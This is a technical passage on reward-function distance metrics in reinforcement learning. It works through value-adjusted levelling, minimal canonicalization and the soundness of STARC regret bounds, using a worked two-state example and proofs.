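| always go | 0, 0, 1, 0 | −2/3, 0, 2/3, 0 | 45° | 2 |
| go/stay | −1/2, 0, 0, −3/2 | −1, 0, 0, −1 | 27° | 3 |

K is the largest factor by which VAL can increase a reward's L∞ norm. If every entry of R is at most M in absolute value, then Q^π and V^π are at most M/(1−γ) in absolute value and their difference is at most 2M/(1−γ), so K is at most 2/(1−γ). This limit is 4 in the example, and the always-stay policy reaches it. The uniform policy has a much smaller K because it mixes the two states after one step, so the future values after staying and going are similar and mostly cancel in the subtraction. At the discount rate of 0.95 that Skalse and colleagues used in their tests on random environments, the limit is 40.

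The distance between A and B therefore depends on π, as do the constants in the regret bounds. The theory does not identify any policy as the right one. Minimal canonicalization requires choosing a norm instead of a policy.

Skalse and colleagues chose the uniform policy for their experiments because they wanted a value function that would be easy to estimate. They preferred a random policy to a deterministic one because following a deterministic policy means taking only one action in each state, which may leave large parts of the environment unexplored. The uniform policy is also convenient because it makes the outputs of value-adjusted levelling average to zero over all transitions.

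However, random actions don't guarantee good exploration. If reaching some part of the environment takes a long sequence of correct actions, the uniform policy will rarely get there, and an estimate of V^π may be poor in those states. This affects only the estimate, and the uniform policy is still valid in such an environment when V^π is computed exactly.

### A value function from another environment

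After the proof in the appendix of *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues add that it holds "regardless of which environment" supplies V^π, but this is true only of potential shaping. They suggest that one could design an environment and a policy to make the value function easy to compute. This would be very useful if the claim held in general, since V^π is the hardest part of the formula to obtain.

The argument for shaping holds in any environment, because V^π(s) drops by Φ(s) under any transition function and the Φ terms still cancel. The output also stays in the class of R, since V^π is still a function of states, as long as the final averaging uses the real transition function. The map remains linear.

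The argument for S'-redistribution fails because a redistribution term Z has an expected value of zero under the real transition probabilities but can have a nonzero one under others. Z then changes the borrowed value function, and nothing else in the formula cancels the change.

Reward X shows this. Take V^π for the uniform policy from an environment with the same two states and actions, but where every action leads to state 1 or state 2 with probability 1/2 each. Staying in state 1 now leads to state 2 half the time, so the transition that X rewards is possible. A random action in state 1 earns 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 on average, and one in state 2 earns nothing. The equations become

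V^π(1) = 1/4 + (V^π(1) + V^π(2))/4,

V^π(2) = 0 + (V^π(1) + V^π(2))/4,

and their solution is V^π(1) = 3/8 and V^π(2) = 1/8. In the original environment, staying in state 1 always leads back to state 1, and X pays nothing for it. The output for this transition is therefore

0 − 3/8 + 1/2 × 3/8 = −3/16.

The remaining outputs are −5/16 for going from state 1, −1/16 for staying in state 2 and 1/16 for going from it. All policies still score the same under this output (−1/4), so it is in the right class. But a canonicalization function must send X to zero, because X is equivalent to the zero reward.

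Dividing by a norm makes the error severe. X and −X both tie all policies, so their distance should be zero, but their outputs are non-zero and opposite, which puts them at the maximum L2 distance of 2 after division. Rewards that should be far apart can also end up close together. A + 1000X and −A + 1000X rank policies in opposite orders, but 1000X contributes entries as large as 312.5 in absolute value to both outputs, while A contributes less than 1 to each entry. After division, the two outputs are almost identical.

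The borrowed value function effectively undoes part of the canonicalization. In this example, the image has four dimensions instead of two, and the two extra dimensions do not affect the ranking of policies. Some redistributions still leave the output unchanged because their effects on the borrowed value function happen to cancel, but only invariance to potential shaping is guaranteed.

A natural repair is to average R over next states in the real environment, then compute V^π in the other environment from this averaged reward. Redistribution then has no effect, because the averaged reward is the same for R and R + Z. If the other environment is the one with random next states, the repair reproduces VAL exactly, since the uniform policy also moves between the two states at random in the real environment. In general, though, the repair breaks invariance to shaping. The averaged shaping term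 contains Φ at the real next state, but the path in the other environment continues from a different state, so the terms no longer cancel from step to step. For example, if every action in the other environment leads to state 1, shaping with Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 2 lowers every entry of the output by 1/2.

The general proof of both invariances therefore requires the real transition function in both the value function and the averaging. The policy and the distribution over starting states can be chosen freely. This leaves some room to design an easier computation, but much less than the remark implies.

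The version of *STARC* published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024 still contains the remark. Skalse and Abate repeated the proof later that year without the remark. The error doesn't affect the formula, which defines a valid canonicalization function whenever V^π comes from the environment in question.

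## Minimal canonicalization

Value-adjusted levelling (VAL) depends on a policy, and minimal canonicalization on a norm. Skalse and colleagues call a canonicalization function c minimal for a norm n if

n(c(R)) ≤ n(R')

for every reward R and every R' in the class of R. In other words, c picks a shortest reward in each class.

Equivalently, c is minimal if it never makes a reward longer, meaning that n(c(R)) ≤ K·n(R) holds with K = 1. If c is minimal, c(R) can't be longer than R, because R belongs to its own class. Conversely, suppose c never lengthens a reward, and take any R' in the class of R. Then c(R') = c(R), so c(R) is no longer than R'. None of the four VAL functions tried in the two-state example is minimal for the L∞ norm, since their values of K range from 1.25 to 4. Skalse and colleagues state that minimal functions lead to tighter regret bounds.

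A minimal canonicalization function is a linear map that takes each reward to one with the smallest norm in its equivalence class. For some norms, no such map exists.

### Weighted L2 norms

A weighted L2 norm is the square root of a sum of squared entries, each multiplied by a positive weight. Skalse and colleagues prove that every such norm has exactly one minimal canonicalization function.

Let Y be the subspace of trivial rewards again, and let D be the set of all rewards at right angles to everything in Y. For a weighted norm, "at right angles" has to use the same weights: the weighted sum of the products of entries is zero. Every reward then splits in exactly one way into a part in D and a part in Y,

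R = R_D + R_Y,

and the minimal function is c(R) = R_D. It is linear, because the parts of a sum are the sums of the parts. It stays in the class of R, because it only removes a member of Y. Two equivalent rewards differ only in their Y parts, so they have the same output.

Any other member of the class has the form R_D + T, where T is a non-zero member of Y. Since R_D and T are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives

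n(R_D + T)² = n(R_D)² + n(T)²,

which is larger than n(R_D)². So R_D is the only shortest reward in its class, and no other function can be minimal. The same proof works for any norm that comes from an inner product, with or without separate weights for the entries.

### An explicit form

For the plain L2 norm, the search for the shortest reward splits into two smaller problems. Suppose we have already chosen a potential Φ. Let r(s,a) be the expected reward of action a in state s under R, and let

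q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s)

be the expected reward after shaping. Redistribution can set the |S| entries for this state and action to any values with expectation q(s,a). The shortest choice makes them proportional to the transition probabilities:

c(R)(s,a,s') = q(s,a) · τ(s'|s,a) / ‖τ(s,a)‖²,

where ‖τ(s,a)‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities. This is the shortest because any further redistribution adds a vector at right angles to the vector of probabilities, which can only increase the length.

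For example, if an action leads to one state with probability 3/4 and to another with probability 1/4, the sum of squared probabilities is 5/8, so the two entries are 1.2q and 0.4q. Their expected value is 0.9q + 0.1q = q, and their squared length is 1.6q². VAL would assign q to both transitions, which gives a squared length of 2q² for these two entries, and would also assign q to the transition to every state the action can't reach.

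It remains to choose Φ. The entries for one state and action have a total squared length of q(s,a)²/‖τ(s,a)‖², so the best Φ minimizes

Σ q(s,a)² / ‖τ(s,a)‖²

over all states and actions. This is a weighted least-squares problem with one unknown per state. It has a single solution. If two potentials gave the same values of q, their difference Ψ would satisfy Ψ(s) = γE[Ψ(S')] for every state and action. In the state where Ψ is largest in absolute value, that is possible only if Ψ is zero.

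The weights 1/‖τ(s,a)‖² give noisy actions more influence on the potential, though nothing about the task calls for this. An action with only one possible outcome has weight 1, while an action with k equally likely outcomes has weight k. This is because the L2 norm weights all entries equally, and a noisy action spreads its reward over more of them. Weighting each squared entry by its transition probability, as in the weighted norms that Skalse and colleagues used in their tests, removes the effect. The shortest reward under that norm has the same value q(s,a) for every next state, as VAL outputs do, and every state-action pair has weight 1 in the least-squares problem. However, impossible transitions have zero weight, so rewards on them don't affect the norm, and the shortest reward is no longer unique if there are any.

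### Conservation of flow

Raising Φ(s) slightly lowers q for every action taken in s and raises it for every action that can lead to s. At the best potential, these two effects on the total squared length cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to each Φ(s) to zero gives the equations that statisticians call normal equations, and in terms of the output they are simple:

total of c(R) over transitions out of s = γ × total of c(R) over transitions into s.

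For every state, the entries of c(R) for transitions out of that state sum to γ times the sum of the entries for transitions into it. Each transition leaves one state and enters one state, so adding these equations over all states shows that the sum of all entries equals γ times itself and must therefore be zero.

In the two-state example all transitions are deterministic, so every weight is 1 and the impossible transitions have reward zero. Shaping A gives −Φ(1)/2 for staying in state 1, Φ(2)/2 − Φ(1) for going from it, 1 − Φ(2)/2 for staying in state 2 and Φ(1)/2 − Φ(2) for going from it. With γ = 1/2, the flow equations for states 1 and 2 simplify to

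1.5Φ(1) = Φ(2),

1.5Φ(2) = Φ(1) + 0.5,

so Φ(1) = 0.4 and Φ(2) = 0.6. For B, the left-hand sides are the same, and the right-hand sides are Φ(2) + 1 and Φ(1). The results are:

| Reward | Φ(1), Φ(2) | 1, stay | 1, go | 2, stay | 2, go | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.70 |
| B | 1.2, 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.80 |
| X | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

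For A, the outflow from state 1 is −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3. The inflow, from staying in state 1 and moving there from state 2, is −0.2 − 0.4 = −0.6, twice the outflow.

### The directions in which policies differ

Occupancy measures satisfy the flow equations with one added term. The discounted visits to transitions out of a state equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted visits to transitions into it. Subtracting one policy's occupancy measure from another's cancels the starting probabilities, so the difference satisfies the flow equations exactly. For each state and action, the entries of the difference are also proportional to the transition probabilities, because the environment, not the policy, determines where an action leads.

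This resemblance arises because the trivial rewards, which make up Y, are exactly those orthogonal to every difference between two occupancy measures. For the plain L2 norm, D is therefore the span of these differences, and the minimal function is the orthogonal projection onto D.

Each canonical reward is a multiple of a single difference between two occupancy measures. Skalse and colleagues note that the set of occupancy measures has a nonempty interior within the flat space that contains it. A short enough step from a point in this interior, in any direction in D, therefore leads to the occupancy measure of another policy.

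For B, the two policies are easy to find. The output is 0.4 times the occupancy measure of go/stay minus that of stay/go:

0.4 × [(0, 0.5, 1.5, 0) − (1.5, 0, 0, 0.5)] = (−0.6, 0.2, 0.6, −0.2).

These are the best and worst policies under B. For A, the output is the occupancy measure of stay/stay, (1, 0, 1, 0), minus (1.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4). The second vector is the occupancy measure of a randomized policy that stays with probability 12/13 in state 1 and 3/7 in state 2.

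The canonical reward can be read as the direction in the space of occupancy measures in which J rises fastest. Two rewards are close if their directions are close. If the angle between the directions is θ, the distance between the rewards, defined as half the L2 distance after normalization, is sin(θ/2). The angle between A and B is about 37 degrees, so their distance is 0.315.

Skalse and Abate list the projection onto the subspace parallel to the occupancy measures as "one more canonicalisation function", after the minimal one for weighted L2 norms. If the projection is orthogonal, it is the minimal function for the unweighted L2 norm, so it isn't a separate example. The minimal function for a weighted L2 norm is generally different, because the weights change which rewards are orthogonal to Y.

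The starting distribution doesn't affect the output, even though it affects every occupancy measure. It doesn't appear in the least-squares problem, and it cancels when we subtract one occupancy measure from another.

### Comparison with value-adjusted levelling

The table compares the squared L2 lengths of A and B, over all eight entries, with those of their canonical forms. The last column is half the L2 distance between A and B after normalization. VAL uses the uniform policy here.

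| Canonical form | Squared length for A | Squared length for B | Distance from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original reward) | 1 | 4 | – |
| zero-stay | 5 | 8 | 0.160 |
| zero-go | 1 | 0.89 | 0.383 |
| VAL | 1.625 | 2 | 0.290 |
| minimal | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.315 |

VAL makes A longer than it was originally. Half of the new squared length comes from repeating each number on an impossible transition. The squared length over the four possible transitions alone is 0.8125, still more than 0.70, because VAL shapes A with the potential (0.25, 0.75) instead of (0.4, 0.6).

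A different policy wouldn't make VAL agree with the minimal function. VAL outputs always average to zero over the policy's actions in each state, but in the minimal form of A, both actions in state 1 have negative rewards, so no policy can average them to zero. The minimal function balances flows between states to make the rewards as small as possible overall, so its rewards don't have to average to zero within each state.

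Shorter canonical rewards don't necessarily lead to smaller distances, because normalization divides out their lengths and the distance depends only on the angle between them. In the table, the minimal form gives a larger distance than VAL and a smaller one than the zero-go form. Minimality does guarantee that c doesn't magnify differences between rewards before normalization. Since c is linear, c(R₁) − c(R₂) equals c(R₁ − R₂), which is at most as long as R₁ − R₂.

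### Other norms

Skalse and colleagues point out that their proof leaves open whether minimal functions exist, or are unique, for norms outside the weighted L2 family. An environment with one state shows how the minimal reward can depend on the norm. Every action leads back to the same state, so redistributing reward across next states changes nothing, and potential shaping can only subtract the same number from the reward for every action. To get the reward with the smallest norm, we subtract the mean under L2, the median under L1, and the midrange (the number halfway between the largest and smallest rewards) under L∞.

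With three actions, only subtracting the median gives the shortest reward under the L1 norm, and only subtracting the midrange does so under the L∞ norm. Neither rule is linear. The rewards (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both have a median of 0, so the L1 rule leaves them unchanged. Their sum, (1, 1, 0), has a median of 1, so the rule changes it to (0, 0, −1). The L∞ rule subtracts 1/2 from every entry of all three rewards. Its outputs for the first two add up to (0, 0, −1), but its output for their sum is (1/2, 1/2, −1/2). Since canonicalization functions must be linear, none is minimal for either norm in this environment.

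With two actions, the midrange is the mean, so the L∞ norm has the same single minimal function as the L2 norm. The L1 norm has infinitely many, because subtracting any number between the two rewards gives the same L1 length. For example, one can subtract the mean, the first action's reward, or any fixed weighted average of the two rewards.

Skalse and Abate say in a footnote that minimal functions are not unique for L∞. They argue that because the norm's unit ball is a cube, with flat faces, a class will "always contain multiple rewards" of the same minimal length. The one-state environment is a counterexample to "always", but the statement does hold for A in the two-state example. A's shortest L∞ forms have the entries −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 on the possible transitions, and can have any value from −0.5 to 0.5 on each of the four impossible ones.

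In the two-state example, however, no linear map can always select one of the shortest rewards. Every entry of c(R) is a weighted sum of the entries of R. If c never increases the L∞ norm, the absolute values of the weights for each output entry add up to at most 1. The weights must also give zero for every trivial reward, so they satisfy the flow equations and are zero on impossible transitions. Under these constraints, the output for a "stay" transition can put a weight of at most 1/2 on that transition's original reward, and the output for a "go" transition at most 1/3. These four weights therefore add up to at most 5/3. For any projection, however, they must add up to the dimension of the image, which is 2 here.

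By the same calculation, every canonicalization function in this example has K of at least 2 ÷ (5/3) = 1.2 for the L∞ norm. VAL with the uniform policy has K = 1.25, which is close to the smallest K that any linear map can have for this norm.

The median and midrange rules might still be usable. They scale with the reward and vary continuously with it, so they are among the non-linear maps that the theory could probably be extended to cover.

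### Divergence-free rewards

*Calculus on MDPs* had already introduced a minimal form that removes only potential shaping. The paper treats the environment as a graph, with states as nodes and allowed transitions as edges, and adapts vector calculus to it. Potential shaping corresponds to a gradient. The divergence of a reward at a state is the total reward on outgoing transitions minus γ times the total on incoming ones, with optional weights on the transitions and states. A reward is therefore divergence-free exactly when it satisfies the flow equations.

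Jenner and colleagues prove that every reward R is the sum of a divergence-free reward and a shaping term, and that these two parts are orthogonal. By Pythagoras' theorem, as above, the divergence-free part is the unique shortest reward, in the weighted L2 norm, that can be obtained from R by shaping alone. To find the potential, one computes the divergence of R and applies the inverse of the Laplacian, which takes the gradient of a potential and then the divergence of the result. This again means solving a linear system with one equation per state.

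In a deterministic environment, if the graph contains only the possible transitions, the divergence-free reward is the full minimal form, because each action has only one allowed outcome and there is nothing left to redistribute. For A, this gives the same four numbers as before. If the graph includes all eight transitions, the solution changes to Φ = (0.2, 0.3) and the squared length is 0.85 instead of 0.70, because the shaping must also keep the rewards on impossible transitions small. When actions have random outcomes, removing impossible transitions from the graph isn't enough to get the full minimal form, because reward can still move between the possible next states.

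Jenner and colleagues also make the weights explicit because, in a continuous environment, what counts as equal weight depends on the coordinates that describe the states. Measuring the same positions on a stretched scale would change which reward is the shortest. This is easy to miss with a finite list of transitions, where equal weights look neutral. In general, the minimal form avoids the choice of a policy, but the choice of a norm can be just as arbitrary.

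### How expensive it is

Skalse and colleagues left minimal canonicalization functions out of their experiments, calling them "prohibitively expensive to compute" and better suited to theory. They instead tested a potential-only version, which predicted regret about as well as EPIC.

The explicit form contradicts this for the L2 norm and environments of the size they used (32 states and 4 actions). A direct search over redistribution and shaping would have 4,000 unknowns, 3,968 for redistribution and 32 for shaping, which may be why the problem looked so hard. But a formula gives the best redistribution for any given potential, so only the potential's 32 values remain unknown. VAL also requires solving 32 linear equations, to find V^π. In both cases, the coefficients depend only on the environment, so the matrix needs to be factorized only once per environment, however many rewards are compared.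 Elsewhere in the same paper, Skalse and colleagues say that STARC metrics can be computed exactly in small environments, in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions.

Norms other than L2 take more work because each reward requires its own optimization. Skalse and colleagues report that their algorithm for the potential-only version did not converge for L∞. A standard solver could handle that problem at this size, since it can be written as a linear program that minimizes an upper bound on the absolute value of every entry. Even with a faster algorithm, the L∞ and L1 canonicalizations would not be linear in the reward. With one state and three actions, the potential-only version also subtracts the midrange for L∞ or the median for L1, and neither is a linear function of the reward.

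The objection is much stronger for large environments, where the program can only sample transitions. The quantity to minimize contains the square of an expected value. An unbiased estimate of that square requires two independent next states from the same state and action, and ordinary experience provides only one. The weights are another obstacle, because ‖τ(s,a)‖² is the probability that two independent tries of the same action in the same state lead to the same next state. With millions of states, this may happen too rarely to measure. Estimating VAL only requires following a fixed policy, learning its values and averaging over sampled next states.

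In a deterministic environment with continuous states, the plain L2 version fails because it reduces every reward to length zero. Redistribution can set the reward to zero everywhere except at the single next state that each action leads to, and a single point contributes nothing to an integral over next states. A norm that puts its weight on the possible transitions avoids this, and the continuous version of divergence-free rewards in *Calculus on MDPs* allows such a norm.

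These difficulties don't matter in proofs, where the L2-minimal function has become the default. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* uses it with half the L2 distance. Skalse and Abate chose the same metric for their longer paper because it makes proofs easier.

Skalse and Abate use these right angles to prove that rewards with opposite rankings can produce nearly identical behaviour, even if all the rewards considered have the same L2 length. They take a non-trivial reward R at right angles to Y, a tiny positive number ε and a shaping term T, and compare εR + T with −εR + T. Because R and T are at right angles, the two rewards have equal lengths by Pythagoras' theorem, and a suitable T gives them any required length that isn't too small. The rewards are numerically almost identical, so any model that predicts behaviour continuously from rewards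 predicts almost the same policy for both. But they rank all policies in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum.

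## The upper bound on worst-case regret

A distance between a learned reward and the intended one is useful as a safety check only if a small distance rules out a large loss. Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a positive constant U such that, for all rewards R₁ and R₂ and all policies π₁ and π₂ with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

Here R₁ is the intended reward, R₂ is the learned reward, and J₁ and J₂ are J computed under R₁ and R₂. Unless every policy has the same value under R₁, dividing the inequality by the range of J₁ shows that worst-case regret is at most U times d. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is sound.

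### What each factor does

The same U has to work for all pairs of rewards. If U could vary from pair to pair, even the L2 distance would satisfy the bound, because one could always pick a large enough U for each pair. With a single U, the L2 distance fails because εA and −εA have a regret of 1 however small ε is, while the distance between them shrinks to zero as ε does. U may differ between environments, and Skalse and Abate point out that the definition is relative to one transition function and one discount rate.

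Dividing the regret by the range of J₁ makes the bound independent of the scale of R₁. Dividing by the L2 length of R₁ would too, as in a weaker bound for EPIC. But A + 1000X has a length of about 1000 and a range of only 1.5, so switching from the best policy to the worst would count as a loss of 0.0015. Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss should count as large if it is most of the difference in J₁ between the best and worst policies, whatever the length of R₁.

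Dividing by the range also has a weakness, because the range depends on the worst policy. Suppose a reward gives a total of 10 for finishing a task, 0 for doing nothing and −990 for a disaster. Doing nothing then has a regret of only 1% of the range, although it earns none of the reward for the task.

The inequality covers all pairs of policies, while the EPIC bound of Gleave and colleagues covers only the best policies for R₁ and R₂. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proves a bound with the same restriction for a later distance called SRRD. Neither the EPIC bound nor the SRRD bound limits the loss when a program starts at stay/stay and training on B moves it to go/go.

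B gives those two policies the same score, so training may have no reason to move from one to the other. But a strict improvement under B can also lower the score under A. A randomized policy whose occupancy measure is 99% that of stay/stay and 1% that of stay/go scores 0.99 under both A and B. Moving from this policy to go/go raises the score under B from 0.99 to 1 and lowers the score under A from 0.99 to 0.

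Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A distance that is 0 for rewards with the same ranking and 1 for all others is sound with U = 1, because regret never exceeds 1. A sound distance can be large even when the regret is tiny, so it guarantees low regret only when it is small.

### The proof in four steps

The proof uses the standardized rewards s(R₁) and s(R₂), which are the canonical forms divided by their norms. J₁ˢ and J₂ˢ denote the scores under these rewards.

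The first step is that close rewards give every policy close scores. If two rewards differ by at most δ on every transition, a policy's expected rewards differ by at most δ on the first step, γδ on the second, γ²δ on the third, and so on. The sum is δ/(1−γ), so

|J₁(π) − J₂(π)| ≤ L∞(R₁ − R₂) / (1−γ).

A and B differ by at most 1 on any transition, so their scores can differ by at most 2. The largest actual gap is 1, for go/go, because only half of its discounted steps use the one possible transition where A and B differ.

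Any other norm p is equivalent to L∞ here, so the same inequality holds for p with some constant K_p in place of 1/(1−γ). The metric m in the last stage of a STARC metric is admissible, so p is at most some constant K_m times m. The gap in any policy's score between the two standardized rewards is therefore at most G = K_p · K_m · d(R₁, R₂).

Next, the loss is at most twice this gap. Since s(R₂) ranks policies as R₂ does, it ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, so

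J₁ˢ(π₁) ≤ J₂ˢ(π₁) + G ≤ J₂ˢ(π₂) + G ≤ J₁ˢ(π₂) + 2G.

The third step returns to the original reward. Canonicalization changes all scores by the same constant, which cancels when we subtract one policy's score from another's. Only the division by n(c(R₁)) has to be undone:

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) = n(c(R₁)) · [J₁ˢ(π₁) − J₁ˢ(π₂)] ≤ n(c(R₁)) · 2G.

The published proof of this equation contains a small error, because it assumes that c(R) is non-zero whenever R is. X is a counterexample, but the equation still holds for X. Every policy has the same value under X, so both sides are zero.

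The last step replaces n(c(R₁)) with the range of J₁. Both are norms on the image of c, which is finite-dimensional, so n(c(R₁)) is at most a constant K_s times the range. This gives the inequality in the definition, with U = 2 · K_p · K_m · K_s.

### Where the proof needs its assumptions

Because c(R) stays in the class of R, canonicalization can only shift J by a constant, and the second and third steps rely on this. Linearity makes the image of c a vector space, so the equivalence of norms applies in the last step.

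The last step also requires equivalent rewards to have the same output. Suppose c were the identity map. The rewards A + 1000X and −A + 1000X rank all policies in opposite orders, so the regret is 1, but they are only 0.002 apart after division by their L2 lengths. The proof fails at K_s because adding more of X makes a reward arbitrarily long without changing its range, so no constant times the range can bound its L2 length.

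The proof uses the assumption of finitely many states and actions twice, once for K_p and once for K_s, because norms on infinite-dimensional spaces need not be equivalent.

Reachability matters only for K_s. If the program could never get to state 2, a reward that favored one action there over another would still have a positive norm after canonicalization, but its range would be zero because it would affect no policy's score. Skalse and Abate show how reachability prevents this. A policy that gives every action a positive probability visits every reachable state, so one can recover the policy from its occupancy measure by dividing the visits to each state-action pair by the visits to the state. Different policies of this kind therefore have different occupancy measures. The policies have |S|(|A|−1) free parameters, and the occupancy measures lie in a flat space of the same dimension. By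 invariance of domain, a theorem in topology, a continuous one-to-one map between spaces of equal dimension sends open sets to open sets. The set of occupancy measures therefore contains a small ball, and the score under a non-zero reward in the image of c can't be constant on it.

The environment has to stay fixed because the transition function and the discount rate determine both c and J. The distribution over starting states doesn't affect the distance if neither c nor n depends on it, but it does affect the range of J, and therefore U.

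### A shorter argument for the minimal L2 metric

The four steps prove that U exists, but they aren't an efficient way to calculate it. Skalse and colleagues note that K_p may be larger than necessary and one could tighten the bound for particular metrics. A shorter argument gives a better constant for the standard metric of Skalse and Abate, which is half the L2 distance between normalized minimal forms.

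Let u₁ and u₂ be the standardized rewards, which are now vectors of length 1, and let Δ be the occupancy measure of π₁ minus that of π₂. R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high, so u₂ · Δ is zero or negative. Subtracting it can only increase the total:

u₁ · Δ ≤ (u₁ − u₂) · Δ ≤ |u₁ − u₂| · |Δ| ≤ 2d · diameter.

The diameter is the largest distance between any two occupancy measures. The actual loss under R₁ is u₁ · Δ times the length of c(R₁).

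The range of J₁ has a similar description. It is the length of c(R₁) times the width of the set of occupancy measures in the direction u₁, meaning the gap between two parallel walls at right angles to u₁ that just enclose the set. This width is at least the smallest width in any direction within the flat space that contains the set. When we divide the loss by the range, the length of c(R₁) cancels:

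worst-case regret ≤ 2d · diameter / smallest width.

The factor of 2 appears only because d is half the L2 distance. Comparing differences between policies directly avoids the doubling in the second step of the general proof, which allows for a separate error in each policy's score.

### The bound for A and B

In the two-state example, the occupancy measures form a kite with the four deterministic policies at its corners. One diagonal runs from go/stay to stay/go and has length √5 ≈ 2.236. The other runs from stay/stay to go/go and has length 2. The diameter is therefore √5. The smallest width is 1.793, measured at right angles to the side between stay/go and go/go. The constant is 2 × 2.236 / 1.793 = 2.49.

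The minimal forms of A and B are 0.315 apart, so the worst-case regret is at most 2.49 × 0.315 = 0.785. With K_p = 2, K_m = 2 and K_s = 1/1.793, the general proof gives U = 4.46 and a bound of 1.40, which isn't useful because regret can't exceed 1.

The true worst-case regret is 2/3, which occurs when moving from stay/stay to go/go. No pair of policies does worse, including randomized ones, because A is the sum of A − B and B. A permitted move does not lower the score under B, so its loss under A is at most its loss under A − B. The scores under A − B are 0 for stay/stay and stay/go, −0.5 for go/stay and −1 for go/go, so the loss is at most 1. Dividing by A's range of 1.5 gives 2/3.

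Part of the gap between 0.667 and 0.785 comes from using the diameter, √5, when the two policies in the worst case are only 2 apart. The rest arises because u₁ − u₂ isn't quite parallel to the difference between these two policies. The width contributes nothing to the gap, because A ties stay/go and go/go and so points in exactly the direction in which the kite is thinnest.

The distance is symmetric, so the same bound of 0.785 applies whichever reward is the intended one, but the regret can differ. If B is the intended reward and A the learned one, the worst change of policy is from go/go to stay/go. Both policies score 0 under A, but under B go/go scores 1 and stay/go scores 0. The range of B is 2, so the regret is 0.5.

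### How large the constant can get

X gives all policies the same value, so a move from the best policy under A to the worst is allowed under X, and the regret is 1. The distance between A and X is 0.5, so no constant below 2 can work for this metric. In the two-state example, with a constant of 2.49, the bound drops below 1 only for distances under 0.40.

Unrelated rewards are farther apart than that. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* states that almost all pairs of rewards are nearly orthogonal and have a distance close to 0.5. The 0.5 figure seems to be a mistake, because half the L2 distance between two orthogonal unit vectors is √2/2, or about 0.71. With either figure, the bound is informative only for pairs much more alike than typical ones.

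The constant can also grow while the distance stays the same. If the program always starts in state 1, stay/stay and stay/go have the same occupancy measure, and the kite becomes a triangle with a diameter of 2.49 and a smallest width of 1.20. The constant rises to 4.17, and the bound for A and B rises to 1.31, which is too large to be useful. The actual regret happens to remain 2/3.

In other environments a large constant reflects a real danger. Suppose that both actions leave the program where it is, and that it starts in state 2 only 1% of the time. The occupancy measures then form a long, thin rectangle, and the constant is 198. Suppose also that the intended reward gives 1 for choosing "stay" in state 2, and that the learned reward gives an additional 0.0102 for choosing it in state 1. The distance between the two rewards is only 0.0051, but the program starts in state 1 so often that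 the extra reward there outweighs the reward in state 2. Switching from a policy that chooses "stay" only in state 2 to one that chooses it only in state 1 therefore raises the score under the learned reward, while the score under the intended reward falls from the best possible to the worst. The regret is 1 and the bound is 1.01, so the constant has to be about this large.

Skalse and colleagues say that worst-case regret should be proportional to the angle between the two rewards as seen from the set of occupancy measures. This is a fair description when the set is roughly round, but if the set is long and thin, the same angle can correspond to a negligible loss or a total one, depending on the angle's direction.

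The set can also be thin when no state is rare. If there are two actions and N equally likely starting states, and the program can never leave the state it starts in, the set is an N-dimensional cube and the constant is 2√N. For 10,000 states, the constant is 200. No single constant covers every N, which is one way to see why the theorem assumes a finite environment.

The discount rate has no effect on the constant in this last case because a longer horizon scales the diameter and the width of the cube equally. This holds even for γ close to 1, where the factor 1/(1−γ) in the first step of the proof is large. In general, the diameter and the width can grow at different rates.

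### Does minimal canonicalization tighten the bound?

Skalse and colleagues say that minimal canonicalization functions give tighter regret bounds. The factor n(c(R₁)) in the third step could explain this. For a given norm, the minimal function makes this factor as small as possible. The range of J₁ is the same for every canonicalization function, so K_s and the constant U from the proof are also as small as possible. K, the largest factor by which c lengthens a reward, is 1 for minimal functions, but this can't explain the tighter bounds because the soundness proof never uses K.

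The bound is U times d, and both factors depend on the canonicalization. The distance d between A and B is 0.290 under value-adjusted levelling (VAL) with the uniform policy and 0.315 under the minimal form. If we measure lengths over the four possible transitions, the short argument also works for VAL, with U = 2.69. The resulting bound is 0.779, slightly tighter than the 0.785 from the minimal form.

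Over all eight transitions, VAL gives a much worse bound of 1.10, because it repeats every number on an impossible transition and so makes c(A) longer by a factor of √2. The distance is still 0.290, because the repetition lengthens all VAL outputs equally and normalization removes the extra length. The bound is useless because of a defect in the calculation, which counts transitions that no policy can make. Leaving those entries out of the argument recovers 0.779.

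For other pairs, the minimal form gives the tighter bound. Suppose the intended reward is 1 for staying in either state, and the learned reward is 1 for staying in state 1 and 2 for staying in state 2. The distance between them is 0.209 under the minimal form and 0.230 under VAL. Using the intended reward's own range, the bounds are 0.467 and 0.514. The claim therefore holds for the constant, but not for the bound on every pair of rewards.

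For any number k, the loss under R₁ equals the loss under R₁ − kR₂ plus k times the loss under R₂. If k is zero or positive, the second part can't be positive, because R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high. The loss is therefore at most the diameter times the length of c(R₁ − kR₂), and we can choose the k that minimizes this length. The bound based on d amounts to choosing k so that c(R₁) and c(kR₂) have equal lengths, which is rarely the best choice. The minimal function gives the shortest possible c(R₁ − kR₂) for every k, so no other canonicalization function can give a tighter bound of this kind with the same norm.

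The table compares the two kinds of bound, with lengths measured over the possible transitions.

| Intended and learned reward | Worst-case regret | Minimal, from d | VAL, from d | Minimal, best k | VAL, best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.667 | 0.785 | 0.779 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| 1 for any stay; 1 or 2 for a stay | 0.375 | 0.467 | 0.514 | 0.456 | 0.500 |

The tie in the first row is a coincidence. The best k for A and B is 3/4 under both functions, and both functions turn A − 0.75B into the same reward, which is 1/4 for staying and −1/4 for going.

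## The lower bound, and why all STARC metrics agree up to constants

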